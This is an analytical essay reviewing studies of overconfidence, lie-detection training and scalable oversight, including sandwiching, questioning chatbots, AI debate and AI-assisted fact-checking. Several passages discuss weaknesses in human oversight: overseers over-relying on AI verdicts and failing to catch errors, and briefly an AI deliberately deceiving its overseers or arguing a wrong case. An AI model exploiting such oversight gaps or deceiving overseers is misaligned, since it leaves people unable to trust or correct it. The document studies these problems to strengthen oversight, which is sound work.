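In *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) studied confessions rather than denials. They recorded prison inmates confessing truthfully to their own crimes and falsely to other inmates' crimes. Students were generally better than police at telling the two apart, while police were more confident and more likely to believe a confession. In a second experiment, the researchers told everyone that half the confessions were false. This removed the officers' bias, but they became no more accurate and no less confident. A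 company whose labellers flag too many answers could similarly tell them the true proportion of bad ones. That might correct how often they flag answers without making them better at recognising bad ones or less confident that they can.

Misplaced confidence matters a great deal in police interviews. Under the Reid Technique, officers use an initial interview to judge whether a suspect is lying, and interrogate only those they think are. The technique's manual claims that trained investigators can judge correctly 85 per cent of the time. Kassin reports that professionals average 54 per cent in studies. An officer who believes the manual's figure has little reason to reconsider when an innocent person keeps denying the crime.

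### Why confidence rises without accuracy

More material gives people more to build a story from. Someone who knows only that Kidd is a veteran who works in a floral studio has little to work with. Once she has read about his childhood, college and the army, she can connect them into an account of his character that seems to answer every question, whether or not it is true. This explanation fits Oskamp's result well, because he taught the judges no rules and they had no instructor who could have impressed them. It also fits the basketball fans, who know stories about famous teams but none about a win record.

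A lesson can also teach cues that do not predict the truth. The Reid materials mention looking away, slouching and grooming gestures, but Kassin notes that research does not support any of these as signs of lying. Frightened innocent people may do all three. Hartwig and Bond report in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* that most of 158 supposed cues are unrelated to lying and the rest are only weakly related. A student taught these cues who sees a suspect slouch and look away has two new reasons to call him a liar. That would explain why the trained students were surer, gave more reasons and were wrong more often.

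Kassin and Fong's experiment cannot separate these two explanations, because the cues also gave people material for a story. Masip and his colleagues came closer in 2009, in experiments described by Hauch and colleagues. People taught worthless signs of lying called more people liars, and those taught worthless signs of honesty called more people honest. Untrained people showed no such shift. Teaching cues can therefore change verdicts even when the cues are worthless. To test whether it also raises confidence, an experimenter could give one group valid cues, another worthless cues and a third equally long material with no cues.

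Fluency, or how easily people take something in, can raise confidence even when the content stays the same. Omnicuris, a medical education site, cites a 2013 paper by Carpenter and colleagues in which a more fluent instructor made students more confident that they had learned, though they had not learned more. It also cites a 2026 paper by Cate and colleagues, who found that people who learn the easier ideas first remember their past performance more favourably and expect to do better in future. This is a problem for lesson designers, because clear delivery and an easy start are normally signs of good teaching. Fluency does not seem to explain the basketball result well, though, because a team's name does not make a page of statistics easier to read.

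### Does feedback keep confidence in check?

People can be overconfident even when they learn the right answer every time, so a lack of feedback can't fully explain overconfidence. It might still contribute where people rarely find out that they were wrong. Oskamp's judges never learned which of their answers were right, and detectives seldom find out that a suspect they released was guilty.

Sanchez and Dunning (2018), in *Overconfidence among beginners*, asked people to diagnose patients in an imagined zombie apocalypse. The symptoms were only partly reliable, and participants had to learn what they meant case by case. At first, participants were slightly underconfident. According to Duke, in *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse*, they were right 55 per cent of the time and thought they were right 50 per cent of the time. After only a few cases, their confidence rose well above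 their accuracy, an effect that Sanchez and Dunning call the "beginner's bubble".

Sanchez and Dunning traced the bubble to theories that participants formed too eagerly from their first few cases. Someone who sees two patients with swollen glands and the same disease may decide that swollen glands are enough to diagnose it. Later cases challenged such theories, and confidence levelled off for a while as accuracy slowly improved, but then confidence began to rise again. These findings support the story explanation over the absence of feedback, because participants built their stories from early feedback. Even years of feedback may not cure overconfidence. *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, cites two 2025 studies in which Heck and colleagues found that tournament chess players remained overconfident despite the precise, public ratings they receive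 throughout their careers.

The effect of feedback depends largely on what it covers. If a labeller is 85 per cent sure of a verdict and learns that it was wrong, she can reasonably assume it was one of the 15 per cent she expected to get wrong. To see that she is overconfident, she needs to know that only 60 per cent of the verdicts she was 85 per cent sure of were right. Benson and Önkal tested both kinds of feedback on forecasters in 1992. Telling them only what had happened made little difference, while showing them how well their stated probabilities matched the outcomes improved their calibration. This is consistent with the chess result, because players can know their rating and still believe it is too low.

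### When lie-detection training helps

Kassin and Fong's 1999 experiment is an extreme case. Hauch and colleagues combined 30 experiments, with 3,614 participants, that compared people trained in lie detection with untrained people. On average, training improved accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, enough for the average trained person to outscore about 63 per cent of untrained people. Individual results ranged from −0.67 to 1.42, and Kassin and Fong's was the lowest. Blair's team also tested the Reid Technique, using interviews with suspects in real theft cases, and found a gain of 1.26 standard deviations. Given this conflicting result, Kassin and Fong's experiment alone doesn't prove that police training backfires.

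The average may somewhat overstate the benefit of training, because published experiments found a gain of 0.37 and unpublished ones 0.20. The analysis covers only accuracy, so it cannot show whether trained people became surer than their modest improvement justified.

| Type of lesson | Average gain in accuracy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| What people say | 0.65 |
| Body language and voice | 0.28 |
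| Right or wrong after each judgment | 0.19 |
| Several of these combined | 0.34 |
| 5 to 20 minutes long | −0.03 |
| 21 to 60 minutes long | 0.39 |
| Over an hour long | 0.49 |
| Lecture or video only | −0.07 |
| Written instructions only | 0.47 |

Lessons about what people say probably work best because those cues are better. True accounts tend to contain more detail, more spontaneous corrections and more admissions of having forgotten something. These differences are small, but slouching doesn't distinguish true accounts from false ones. The other rows are harder to interpret because nobody randomly assigned experiments to long or short lessons, and a team that took an hour may also have chosen better cues. Practice on examples made no difference, which is surprising given how much trainers rely on it.

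Feedback on whether people were right or wrong did little by itself, and the gain fell to 0.06 without one unusually successful experiment. In three experiments that taught people cues and then gave them feedback, the gains were 0.49, 0.54 and 1.50. Feedback may be most useful to people who already know what to look for. The zombie doctors had to invent their own cues and relied on the wrong ones.

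Some apparent gains could come from a change in how readily people judge statements to be true. Lessons on signs of honesty improved accuracy on true statements by 0.78, while lessons on signs of lying left it unchanged. Most of the experiments reported too little for Hauch and colleagues to separate this kind of bias from the ability to tell truths from lies. Santarcangelo, Cribbie and Ebesu Hubbard (2004) did report results for truths and lies separately. People who learned about verbal cues judged truthful messages more accurately than people who had no lesson, and the two groups did not differ significantly on lies. If the lesson had only made people more trusting, they should have got worse at spotting lies, so this looks like a real improvement, unless the experiment was too small to detect that loss.

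Even a valid cue can mislead people who don't know how to apply it. *Arabic within culture forensic interviews* (2024) tested Arabic speakers who watched either a truthful interviewee or a lying one. Among those who watched the liar, 43 per cent of people given no instructions judged him correctly, compared with 23 per cent of those told to look at how detailed his answers were. The instruction did not change their confidence. Observers rated the truthful account as more detailed, so the cue was valid, but each person saw only one interview and had nothing to compare it with. Because the study used only one liar, the size of the drop is unreliable.

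People may do better still when they can ask questions. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which 33 students took a quiz with cash prizes and could cheat while the researcher was out of the room. Four did. An expert interrogator, who was qualified in the Reid Technique and trained police and soldiers, then interviewed each student for about four minutes and judged all 33 correctly. Calling everyone honest would have scored 88 per cent, but catching all four cheats without accusing anyone else is still impressive, and the experiments with recordings gave no reason to expect it. Perhaps the expert's training helped because it covered how to draw out evidence. That skill is hard to teach, however, and learners may not notice that they lack it. *Translating theory into practice*, an evaluation of a lie-detection workshop, found that detectives often thought they had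 used the workshop's techniques when they had not.

### Short lessons and AI-generated images

Recent work suggests that the problem extends well beyond police stations. *"Blips" of Knowledge Reduce Accuracy and Increase Confidence* (The Learning Scientists, 2026) reviews a study in which short pieces of medical information made people less accurate and more confident. The labeller was in a similar position after her two-page lesson on head injuries. *Learning More Than You Can Know* finds that introductory education leads people to overestimate how much they know. This might be why she also felt surer about small children, whom the lesson never mentioned.

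Training people to spot AI-generated images has worked better in at least one case. The intelligence analysts whom Kamali and colleagues taught became better at telling real images from fakes. The most likely reason is that the cues were good, since many AI-generated images had malformed hands, whereas slouching is not a reliable sign of lying.

Those cues can stop working, though, as developers improve image generators. An analyst who still checks the hands after generators can draw them correctly will find nothing wrong, and may trust a fake more than she would have without the lesson. She would feel no less confident, since the checklist would seem as useful as when she learned it. The lesson also wouldn't help her with AI-generated text, which needs different cues. An employer can guard against outdated cues by regularly testing analysts on images from the newest generators and asking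 each time how sure they are.

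## Does studying an AI's answer help people catch its mistakes?

An overseer who doubts an AI system's answer can study it by asking the system to explain itself, pressing it on details or checking its claims elsewhere. This teaches her about the case she is judging, whereas a lesson on head injuries covers a whole subject. Much of what she learns comes from the system whose mistakes she hopes to catch.

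### People who outscored their chatbot

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported a hopeful early result from a simplified sandwiching experiment, which used published answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions alone and with a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. Others were about short stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had only five minutes to consult each story, while the chatbot had the full text.

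| | People alone | Chatbot alone, at its best | People with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Story questions | 49% | 67% | 77% |

People who used the chatbot scored higher than they did unaided and higher than the chatbot did alone. They also became much more confident. On exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent, which took them from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident.

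The results come from only four people on each task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group who did very well alone (84 per cent on the exams, 89 per cent on the stories), because a sandwiching test requires people who know less than the model. That is a fair reason, but these were also the people the chatbot was least likely to help. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which real overseers cannot do. This probably mattered little, since their accuracy with the chatbot barely improved between the first and second halves of the work.

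In this experiment, Recchia and colleagues suspected selective deference, meaning that people relied on the chatbot only when they didn't know the answer. They found some support for this in the original data. On exam questions, participants sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages before answering correctly and 5.6 before answering wrongly. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examining the chatbot exposed its errors, we might expect longer conversations to end in better answers.

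But people probably ask more about hard questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong, so this pattern could appear even if every message helped. The story questions showed no such pattern, and there participants checked what the chatbot told them by asking it for quotations and searching the text for them. Selective deference may therefore explain much of the gain on the exams, but it explains the gain on the stories less convincingly.

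### Questioning a model that is usually right

In their own first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two possible answers. Participants answered alone, talked to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. When asked directly, the model got three of each person's four questions right. The researchers told participants that it was right most of the time but not always, and passed on tips from the 2022 experiment, such as restarting the conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself.

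The conversations raised participants' chance of a correct answer from 0.56 to 0.69, according to a statistical model. But their actual final accuracy was 0.71, and they would have scored 0.75 by accepting the AI's answer every time. This is a common result. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

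To measure how far the conversations moved people's beliefs, the researchers used *log-odds*. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75 per cent means odds of 3. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In log-odds, a probability of 50 per cent is 0, 75 per cent is 1.10, 90 per cent is 2.20 and 99 per cent is 4.60. Moving from 90 to 99 per cent counts for over six times as much as moving from 50 to 59, which is reasonable because the move to 99 cuts the remaining doubt from 10 per cent to 1.

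After participants questioned the model, their belief in its answer rose by 1.51 on this scale when the answer was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. For someone who started out undecided, that is a rise from 50 to 82 per cent for a right answer and from 50 to 69 per cent for a wrong one. So people came to believe even the wrong answers more, though they picked up some signs of error, since their belief in those answers rose less.

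Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (37.5 per cent) answered it correctly. Given their overall score, they must have answered about 82 per cent of the questions the model got right correctly. Before the conversations, they had scored 55 per cent across all the questions. If they had scored about the same on the ones the model got wrong, talking to it lowered their score on those by about 17 points.

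The researchers read all 72 conversations in which the participant ended up choosing the right answer. In 20 of them, the model had switched to supporting that answer, so there was no error left to catch. In a few others, participants seem to have been lucky or clicked the wrong button. In the remaining 40, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. That is about one in five of the model's errors. Looking for contradictions is sensible, but it would fail against a model that makes the same mistake every time.

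### Hearing both sides

Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before they talked to the model. They moved less towards the model's answer than the others did (1.07 compared with 1.60), and they were right more often when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, so it is weaker evidence. Overall accuracy was 73 per cent for people who had read both arguments and 69 per cent for the others, but the planned test found no clear benefit.

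Their Brier scores, which combine accuracy and confidence, were worse, at 0.376 compared with 0.329. It seems odd that people could catch more errors and still get a worse score, but an example shows how it can happen. Suppose the model is right on 75 of 100 questions. One group accepts all its answers and is 80 per cent sure each time. Another group rejects 20 of its answers, of which ten were wrong and ten were right, and is only 60 per cent sure of any verdict. Both groups get 75 questions right, and they score

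0.75 × 0.20² + 0.25 × 0.80² = 0.19 (accepting everything)

0.75 × 0.40² + 0.25 × 0.60² = 0.21 (doubting)

The doubters caught ten of the model's 25 errors and the others caught none, but the doubters scored worse because they were right far more often than they thought. Recchia and colleagues give a similar explanation for their own result, that people who had not read both arguments trusted the model more and the model was usually right. If both groups in the example had kept their confidence levels but been right only half the time, the doubters would have had the better score, 0.26 against 0.34.

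(The example's scores show only the direction of the effect. Some researchers add up the squared errors for both possible answers, which doubles every Brier score, so the published figures are best compared only with each other.)

### Twenty minutes of research per question

Participants in that experiment could not look anything up. In the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each, on law, surgery and Lojban, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each question online. They read GPT-4's answer before doing the research, and it was again right three-quarters of the time. They stated their probabilities before seeing the answer, after reading it and after the research.

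Half of them also received six AI-written questions to guide their research. For example, when the task was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meanings of the two verbs that differed between the options, which a careful person might do anyway.

The guidance did not help. People who received it were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for people who did not. Among the first 67 participants, those with guidance did slightly worse. Among the other 39, who could earn $15 for each correct answer, the difference disappeared. The guidance also made people a little less willing to believe GPT-4 when it was right, without making them more sceptical when it was wrong.

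Poor guidance could explain that. For the twelve questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, subject experts judged only 28 of its 72 suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. But poor guidance cannot explain why research did so little for the people who had no guidance. The participants spent about 1,700 hours in total and ended up about as accurate as if they had copied GPT-4's answers without doing any research.

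Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73 per cent. The comparison is rough because the experimenters did not assign people to this group at random, and with only ten people the average could easily be off by 8 or 9 points. Individual scores in this group ranged from 50 to 90 per cent, and the top two beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Scores in the main experiment clustered closely around 74 per cent, as they would if most people usually accepted GPT-4's answers. Seeing those answers may have raised the scores of weaker participants and lowered those of stronger ones, but the experiment can't confirm this because nobody did the task both ways.

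### Confirmation bias or misleading evidence?

After researching GPT-4's answer, participants were more confident in it than they had been on first reading, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and someone who confirms two or three of them may come to trust the conclusion too, even though the mistake lies elsewhere.

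The labeller could easily check only the reasons the chatbot gives and miss what it left out. Suppose it tells a patient on blood thinners that he can stay at home after a knock to the head because he never lost consciousness and feels well. She looks up both signs and finds that they are reassuring. Her searches all support the chatbot's advice, but she hasn't learned that his medicine makes him an exception.

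Other explanations are possible. The questions were hard, and a non-expert can easily misread a legal or surgical source. Much of GPT-4's training text also came from the internet, so where its answers were wrong, the pages participants found may have led even an unbiased reader to the same mistake.

The instructions may also have contributed. The researchers told the first 67 participants to spend any leftover time verifying specific claims in the AI's answer, which can lead people to collect true statements that support a false conclusion. Later participants didn't get this instruction and were paid for correct answers, but they also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Neither the instruction nor a lack of incentive can therefore fully explain the increase in confidence.

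Becoming surer of a wrong answer can also be rational. Suppose an AI system is right 75 per cent of the time, and a person who researches its answers finds support for 90 per cent of the right ones and 70 per cent of the wrong ones. If she knew these rates, she would raise her confidence in an answer from 75 to 79 per cent when she found support and lower it to 50 per cent when she found none. She would become surer of most of the wrong answers, but her average confidence in them would fall to about 71 per cent because the drops are much larger than the rises.

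In the experiment the average rose, which suggests that people treated supporting evidence as stronger than it was. They may have done so because of confirmation bias, or because they didn't know how easy it is to find support for a wrong answer. But the test had only twelve wrong answers, so a few questions with unusually bad sources could have raised the average.

Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A better test would show some participants the AI's answer and others an equally well-written argument for the opposite answer, then let them all research the same question. If people mostly find support for whatever they read first, the two groups will end up further apart than if they had started without an answer. If the sources are misleading, both groups will move towards the same wrong answer.

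If confirmation bias is the problem, a company that employs labellers could have them do their research before they see the chatbot's answer, but that would not help if the sources are misleading. Recchia and colleagues also warn that hiding the answer may not be enough, because an overseer who can guess what the AI would say may be biased towards it anyway.

### When two advisers argue

Debate experiments have produced better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people from New York University, most of them experienced debaters, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters had read a story that the judges had not. Each debater argued for a different answer to a question about it and could use short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 per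 cent after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases.

The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving for debate to make a difference. Later AI debaters did better, and in 2024 Khan and others reported that human judges of AI debates on such questions were right up to 88 per cent of the time.

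Two newer experiments used factual claims instead of stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged statements about COVID-19. Half the judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued both sides or only one, citing scientific sources, and judges could ask it questions. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 and little-known topics in science and technology, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s.

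| Experiment | Who argued | Correct after one adviser | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% |

The advantage of debate is about the same size in all three. The result from Carro and colleagues is the least certain, because the 92 people who judged a debate had started at only 41 per cent, worse than guessing. Guessing again would have raised their score to about 50. Two other groups in the study read debates and then discussed them with other people or with AI systems. Before the discussion, one group's accuracy had risen from 52 to 63 per cent and the other's from 50 to 54, but neither rise was statistically significant. The three groups combined went from about 48 to 59 per cent, so a real but modest benefit is likely.

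Debate also distorted confidence less. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, a single adviser raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, while accuracy fell from 51 to 49 per cent. Oskamp's judges had shown much the same pattern as they read more about Joseph Kidd. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, a debate raised confidence by 10 points, but accuracy rose too. Rahman and colleagues found better Brier scores after debates, 0.231 compared with 0.335 (lower is better). Neither study found that debate eliminated overconfidence. In the study by Carro and colleagues, only 75 per cent of the judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more after a debate were right.

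### An adviser who is wrong half the time

These results seem to conflict with those of Recchia and colleagues, who found no overall benefit from showing people both sides. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team compared debate with. In all three debate experiments, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so trusting it was no better than guessing. In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right three-quarters of the time, so trusting them was hard to beat.

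Rahman and colleagues published separate results for right and wrong advisers, so we can estimate how much this matters. Judges' accuracy rose from about 62 to 84 per cent when the adviser was right and fell from about 61 to 37 per cent when it was wrong. Judges who started with the correct verdict gave it up about half the time if the adviser argued against it. The judges' final scores are close to the 82 and 37.5 per cent in the GPT-3.5 experiment, although the subjects and models were different.

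If judges responded in the same way to an adviser that was right a share *q* of the time, their accuracy would be

0.84 × q + 0.37 × (1 − q)

At *q* = 0.5 this gives about 60 per cent, the score people got. At *q* = 0.75 it gives about 72 per cent, slightly more than the 70 per cent they reached with a debate. By this estimate, people do better with the single adviser than with a debate once the adviser is right about 70 per cent of the time. The estimate is rough, because people might trust a more reliable adviser more, and an AI system's honest mistakes might be more or less persuasive than a false case it was told to defend.

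The experiments therefore support the narrower claim that debate protects people from an adviser that is often wrong or deliberately misleading. That would be valuable if an AI system were trying to deceive its overseers, but it is still unclear whether debate adds anything when the system is usually right and its mistakes aren't deliberate. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method had helped human judges more than a current leading model arguing for an answer it chose itself. The newer study by Carro and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because the researchers assigned the adviser a side.

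### Old models and rarer mistakes

Most of the models in these experiments are well out of date. The chatbot in the first experiment dates from 2022, Recchia and colleagues used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4o came out in 2024. Even Claude Opus 4.5, the newest, is about a year old. A current model would probably write better research guidance than GPT-4 did. It would also contradict itself less often, so people would lose one of the few clues that helped them catch GPT-3.5's mistakes.

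As models improve, it also becomes harder for an overseer to improve on their accuracy. Suppose she checks answers to questions with two possible answers and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the correct ones. To do as well as someone who accepts everything, she needs to catch only 15 per cent of the model's errors if it is right 75 per cent of the time, but 95 per cent of them if it is right 95 per cent of the time.

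## Which kinds of AI help improve labels, and which only pass on the AI's verdict?

An overseer can rarely improve on an AI system that is almost always right, but she may still help when its confidence is low. A company could accept the AI's verdict on most cases and send her the rest. It would then have to choose how much of the AI's work to show her. The sources the AI found might help her reach a better verdict, but she might just adopt its conclusion if she saw it. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in experiments first posted in October 2025.

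### The sentences people judged better than the AI

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking had judged each sentence, and their majority verdict was the golden label.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It broke a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, threw out badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining attempts that produced that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 remaining attempts produced "accurate", its confidence was 61 per cent.

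The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences. In the first wave of the study, 475 online workers without AI help were right 75.1 per cent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for the majority verdict of several workers. Using the workers' verdicts on these 280 sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The researchers chose the 62 per cent cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

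### Ten groups of raters

For the second wave, the researchers split the workers into ten groups, averaging 72 participants each. One group had no help from the fact-checker. Eight saw different selections from its output, ranging from the search results alone to everything, including its confidence. The last group saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Everyone could also search the web.

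On the 280 hard sentences, people without help were right 67.3 per cent of the time, and people who saw only search results and quotations were right 73.3 per cent of the time. (One caption in the paper gives the first figure as 69.3, but the text gives 67.3, which is the only one of the two that fits the separate results in the table.) None of the other displays produced a statistically significant improvement. People who saw two opposing outputs did worst, at 64.9 per cent. This was a weak test of debate, because the outputs were long and the researchers had not trained the fact-checker to argue both sides.

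| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45 per cent figure is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. Adding the AI's confidence to that display gave 84 per cent when the AI was right and again did significant harm when the AI was wrong.

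The bottom row shows *over-reliance*, which means doing worse with help than without it on cases where the helper is wrong. *Under-reliance* means getting a case wrong when the helper had it right. The fullest displays reduced under-reliance the most but also caused the most over-reliance, so their overall benefit was close to zero.

### Copying or learning?

Both assisted groups in the table saw search results and quotations. Also seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. If the reasoning had taught them how to check a sentence, it should have helped them catch some of the AI's mistakes, or at least not made them less accurate.

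Blind copying doesn't fully explain the results either. If people had given the AI's verdict on a random half of the sentences and their own on the other half, they would have scored 86 per cent where the AI was right, as they did, but only 31 per cent where it was wrong. They scored about 45 per cent there, so they must have rejected its wrong verdicts more often than its right ones. In an earlier experiment, people who questioned GPT-3.5 were also convinced more by its right answers than by its wrong ones.

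By contrast, random copying does not seem to explain the gain in the group that saw only search results and quotations. To gain 8 points that way where the AI was right, they would have had to copy 28 per cent of its verdicts, and their accuracy where it was wrong would have dropped from 61.5 to 44 per cent. Instead, it rose slightly. The rise could be chance. By a rough calculation, the true effect where the AI was wrong could be anything from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 10, but a loss of 17, about what random copying would cause, is very unlikely.

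This looks like learning, but it doesn't show that people can recognise misleading evidence. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, not by the quality of its quotations. Suppose a sentence says that anyone who feels well after a knock to the head can stay at home. The fact-checker might quote a hospital's advice, including the exception for people on blood thinners, then overlook the exception and call the sentence accurate. A labeller who sees only the quotation may notice the exception and get the verdict right. If the fact-checker had quoted a page that left out the exception, the labeller might have made the same mistake as the AI. Researchers would need to judge the quotations as well as the verdicts to tell these situations apart.

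The scoring could explain part of the gain. Participants could answer that they were unable to assess a sentence confidently, and the researchers counted that answer as wrong. If the quotations merely led more people to give a verdict, accuracy would rise even if some of them were guessing.

The gain from quotations is also less certain than it first appears, because the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, and one could have come out ahead by chance. They also repeated three of the conditions with new people, who could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80 per cent right. In this repeat, people with the quotations scored 72.4 per cent and people without help scored 68.9, a difference that could easily be chance on its own. But people with the quotations did better both times, and the two results together suggest a real benefit of perhaps 5 points. The bonus did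 not eliminate over-reliance on the AI. Among people who could earn it, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on cases the AI got wrong than those who had no help.

Jain and colleagues conclude that people tend to over-rely on an AI's verdict when it comes with something else, such as reasoning or a confidence figure, but not when it appears alone. Their results hardly support such a fine distinction. When the AI was wrong, a verdict with a confidence figure lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.36, which was barely statistically significant. The largest drop among the groups they treat as unharmed was 0.34.

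Participants also rated their confidence in each verdict on a four-point scale, but the researchers did not use these ratings in their analysis. So we don't know whether quotations made people more confident, or whether people who copied a wrong verdict were as confident as people who worked out a correct one. Online research had made people more confident even in GPT-4's wrong answers, so quotations might well do the same.

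### Did the raters learn with practice?

For the third wave, the researchers opened the task to the whole pool, including people who had done it before. People without help were right on 82.7 per cent of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1 per cent in the first wave. On the 280 hard sentences they were right on 74.1 per cent, up from 67.3 per cent in the second wave. Search results and quotations no longer made a clear difference. People who saw everything, including the AI's confidence, scored 70.0 per cent on the hard sentences, significantly worse than people with no help.

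People who saw the fullest display scored somewhere between 67 and 71 per cent in the second wave, about the same as in the first, so the display had not become more misleading. But people without it had improved, and the display now kept its users from doing as well as they could have done alone.

Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, including practice on fact-checking tasks for other teams. That is plausible, but they compared whole waves and did not report how individuals changed. The pool had roughly 800 active members, of whom 475 took part in the first wave and a similar number in each group of the third, so the waves may have included different people. If half the people in the first wave were right 67.5 per cent of the time and the other half 82.7 per cent, and only the better half came back, average accuracy would rise from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent without anyone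 learning anything. The real change in membership was probably less extreme, but it could still explain part of the gain.

People without help also seem to have worked more slowly by the third wave. In the first wave they gave about 25 verdicts an hour, while the average across all four groups in the third was 13. The other three groups had AI output to read, which takes time, but if people without help had kept up their old pace, those three groups would have averaged only 9, and people reading the quotations had recently managed nearly 15. Extra care could therefore explain some of the improvement. A company would welcome that too, but it would have to keep paying for the extra time, whereas a skill might last.

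Some people in the unassisted group had probably worked with the fact-checker in the second wave. They may also have learned its method of splitting a sentence into claims and searching for each one. If so, the AI's help taught them something they could use without it. The study did not test this, but comparing returning workers who had seen the fact-checker's output with those who had not would show whether it happened.

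The change between waves also affects the study's best result. Shortly before the third wave, the researchers collected more verdicts from people who saw the quotations. Combining their majority verdicts on the hard sentences with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an accuracy of 91.3 per cent, compared with 89.3 when people had no help. But the verdicts without help came from the first wave, and many of the people who saw the quotations may have done the task before. In the third wave, when both groups had had the same chance to practise, accuracy was 90.5 per cent with the quotations and 90.3 without, so they added almost nothing. Sending the hard sentences to people was still more accurate than using the AI alone.

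### Harder tasks and a confident AI

This arrangement works only if the AI's confidence shows where people can do better. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions included science problems, logic puzzles, long stories, facts to look up online, and transcripts in which people judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The main analysis leaves out one source because the AI model, GPT-5-mini, already got 98 per cent of it right.

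On the 952 test questions that remained, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the majority verdict of lay participants 49.9 per cent. Using confidence to choose between them gave 69.3 per cent at best, about four more correct answers than GPT-5-mini alone. That gain could easily be luck, and the study was far too small to confirm an effect of that size.

People were right and the AI wrong on 85 of the questions, so a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have scored 77.8 per cent. The actual method sent only nine of those 85 to people, because the AI was often confident when it was wrong. On the transcripts of possibly deceptive assistants, the AI's confidence had an ROC area of about 0.5, so it was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. This is discouraging because spotting deception is one of the main reasons to keep human overseers.

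The researchers also tried two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. In one, participants saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On 122 test questions, their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the AI's 37.7.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help from GPT-5-mini | 43.5% | 19.3% |
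| Its two most likely answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |

Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance because people improved significantly only where the AI was right. People did no worse where it was wrong, so they did not over-rely on it in the stricter sense of losing accuracy. But they had little accuracy to lose, since they were right only 19.3 per cent of the time, and the AI's second suggestion was presumably right in some cases where its first was wrong. People's choices are better evidence of deference. When the AI's main answer was wrong, 61 per cent still adopted one of its suggestions. They were right 22 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for those who rejected its suggestions, though the people who rejected them may have known more to begin with.

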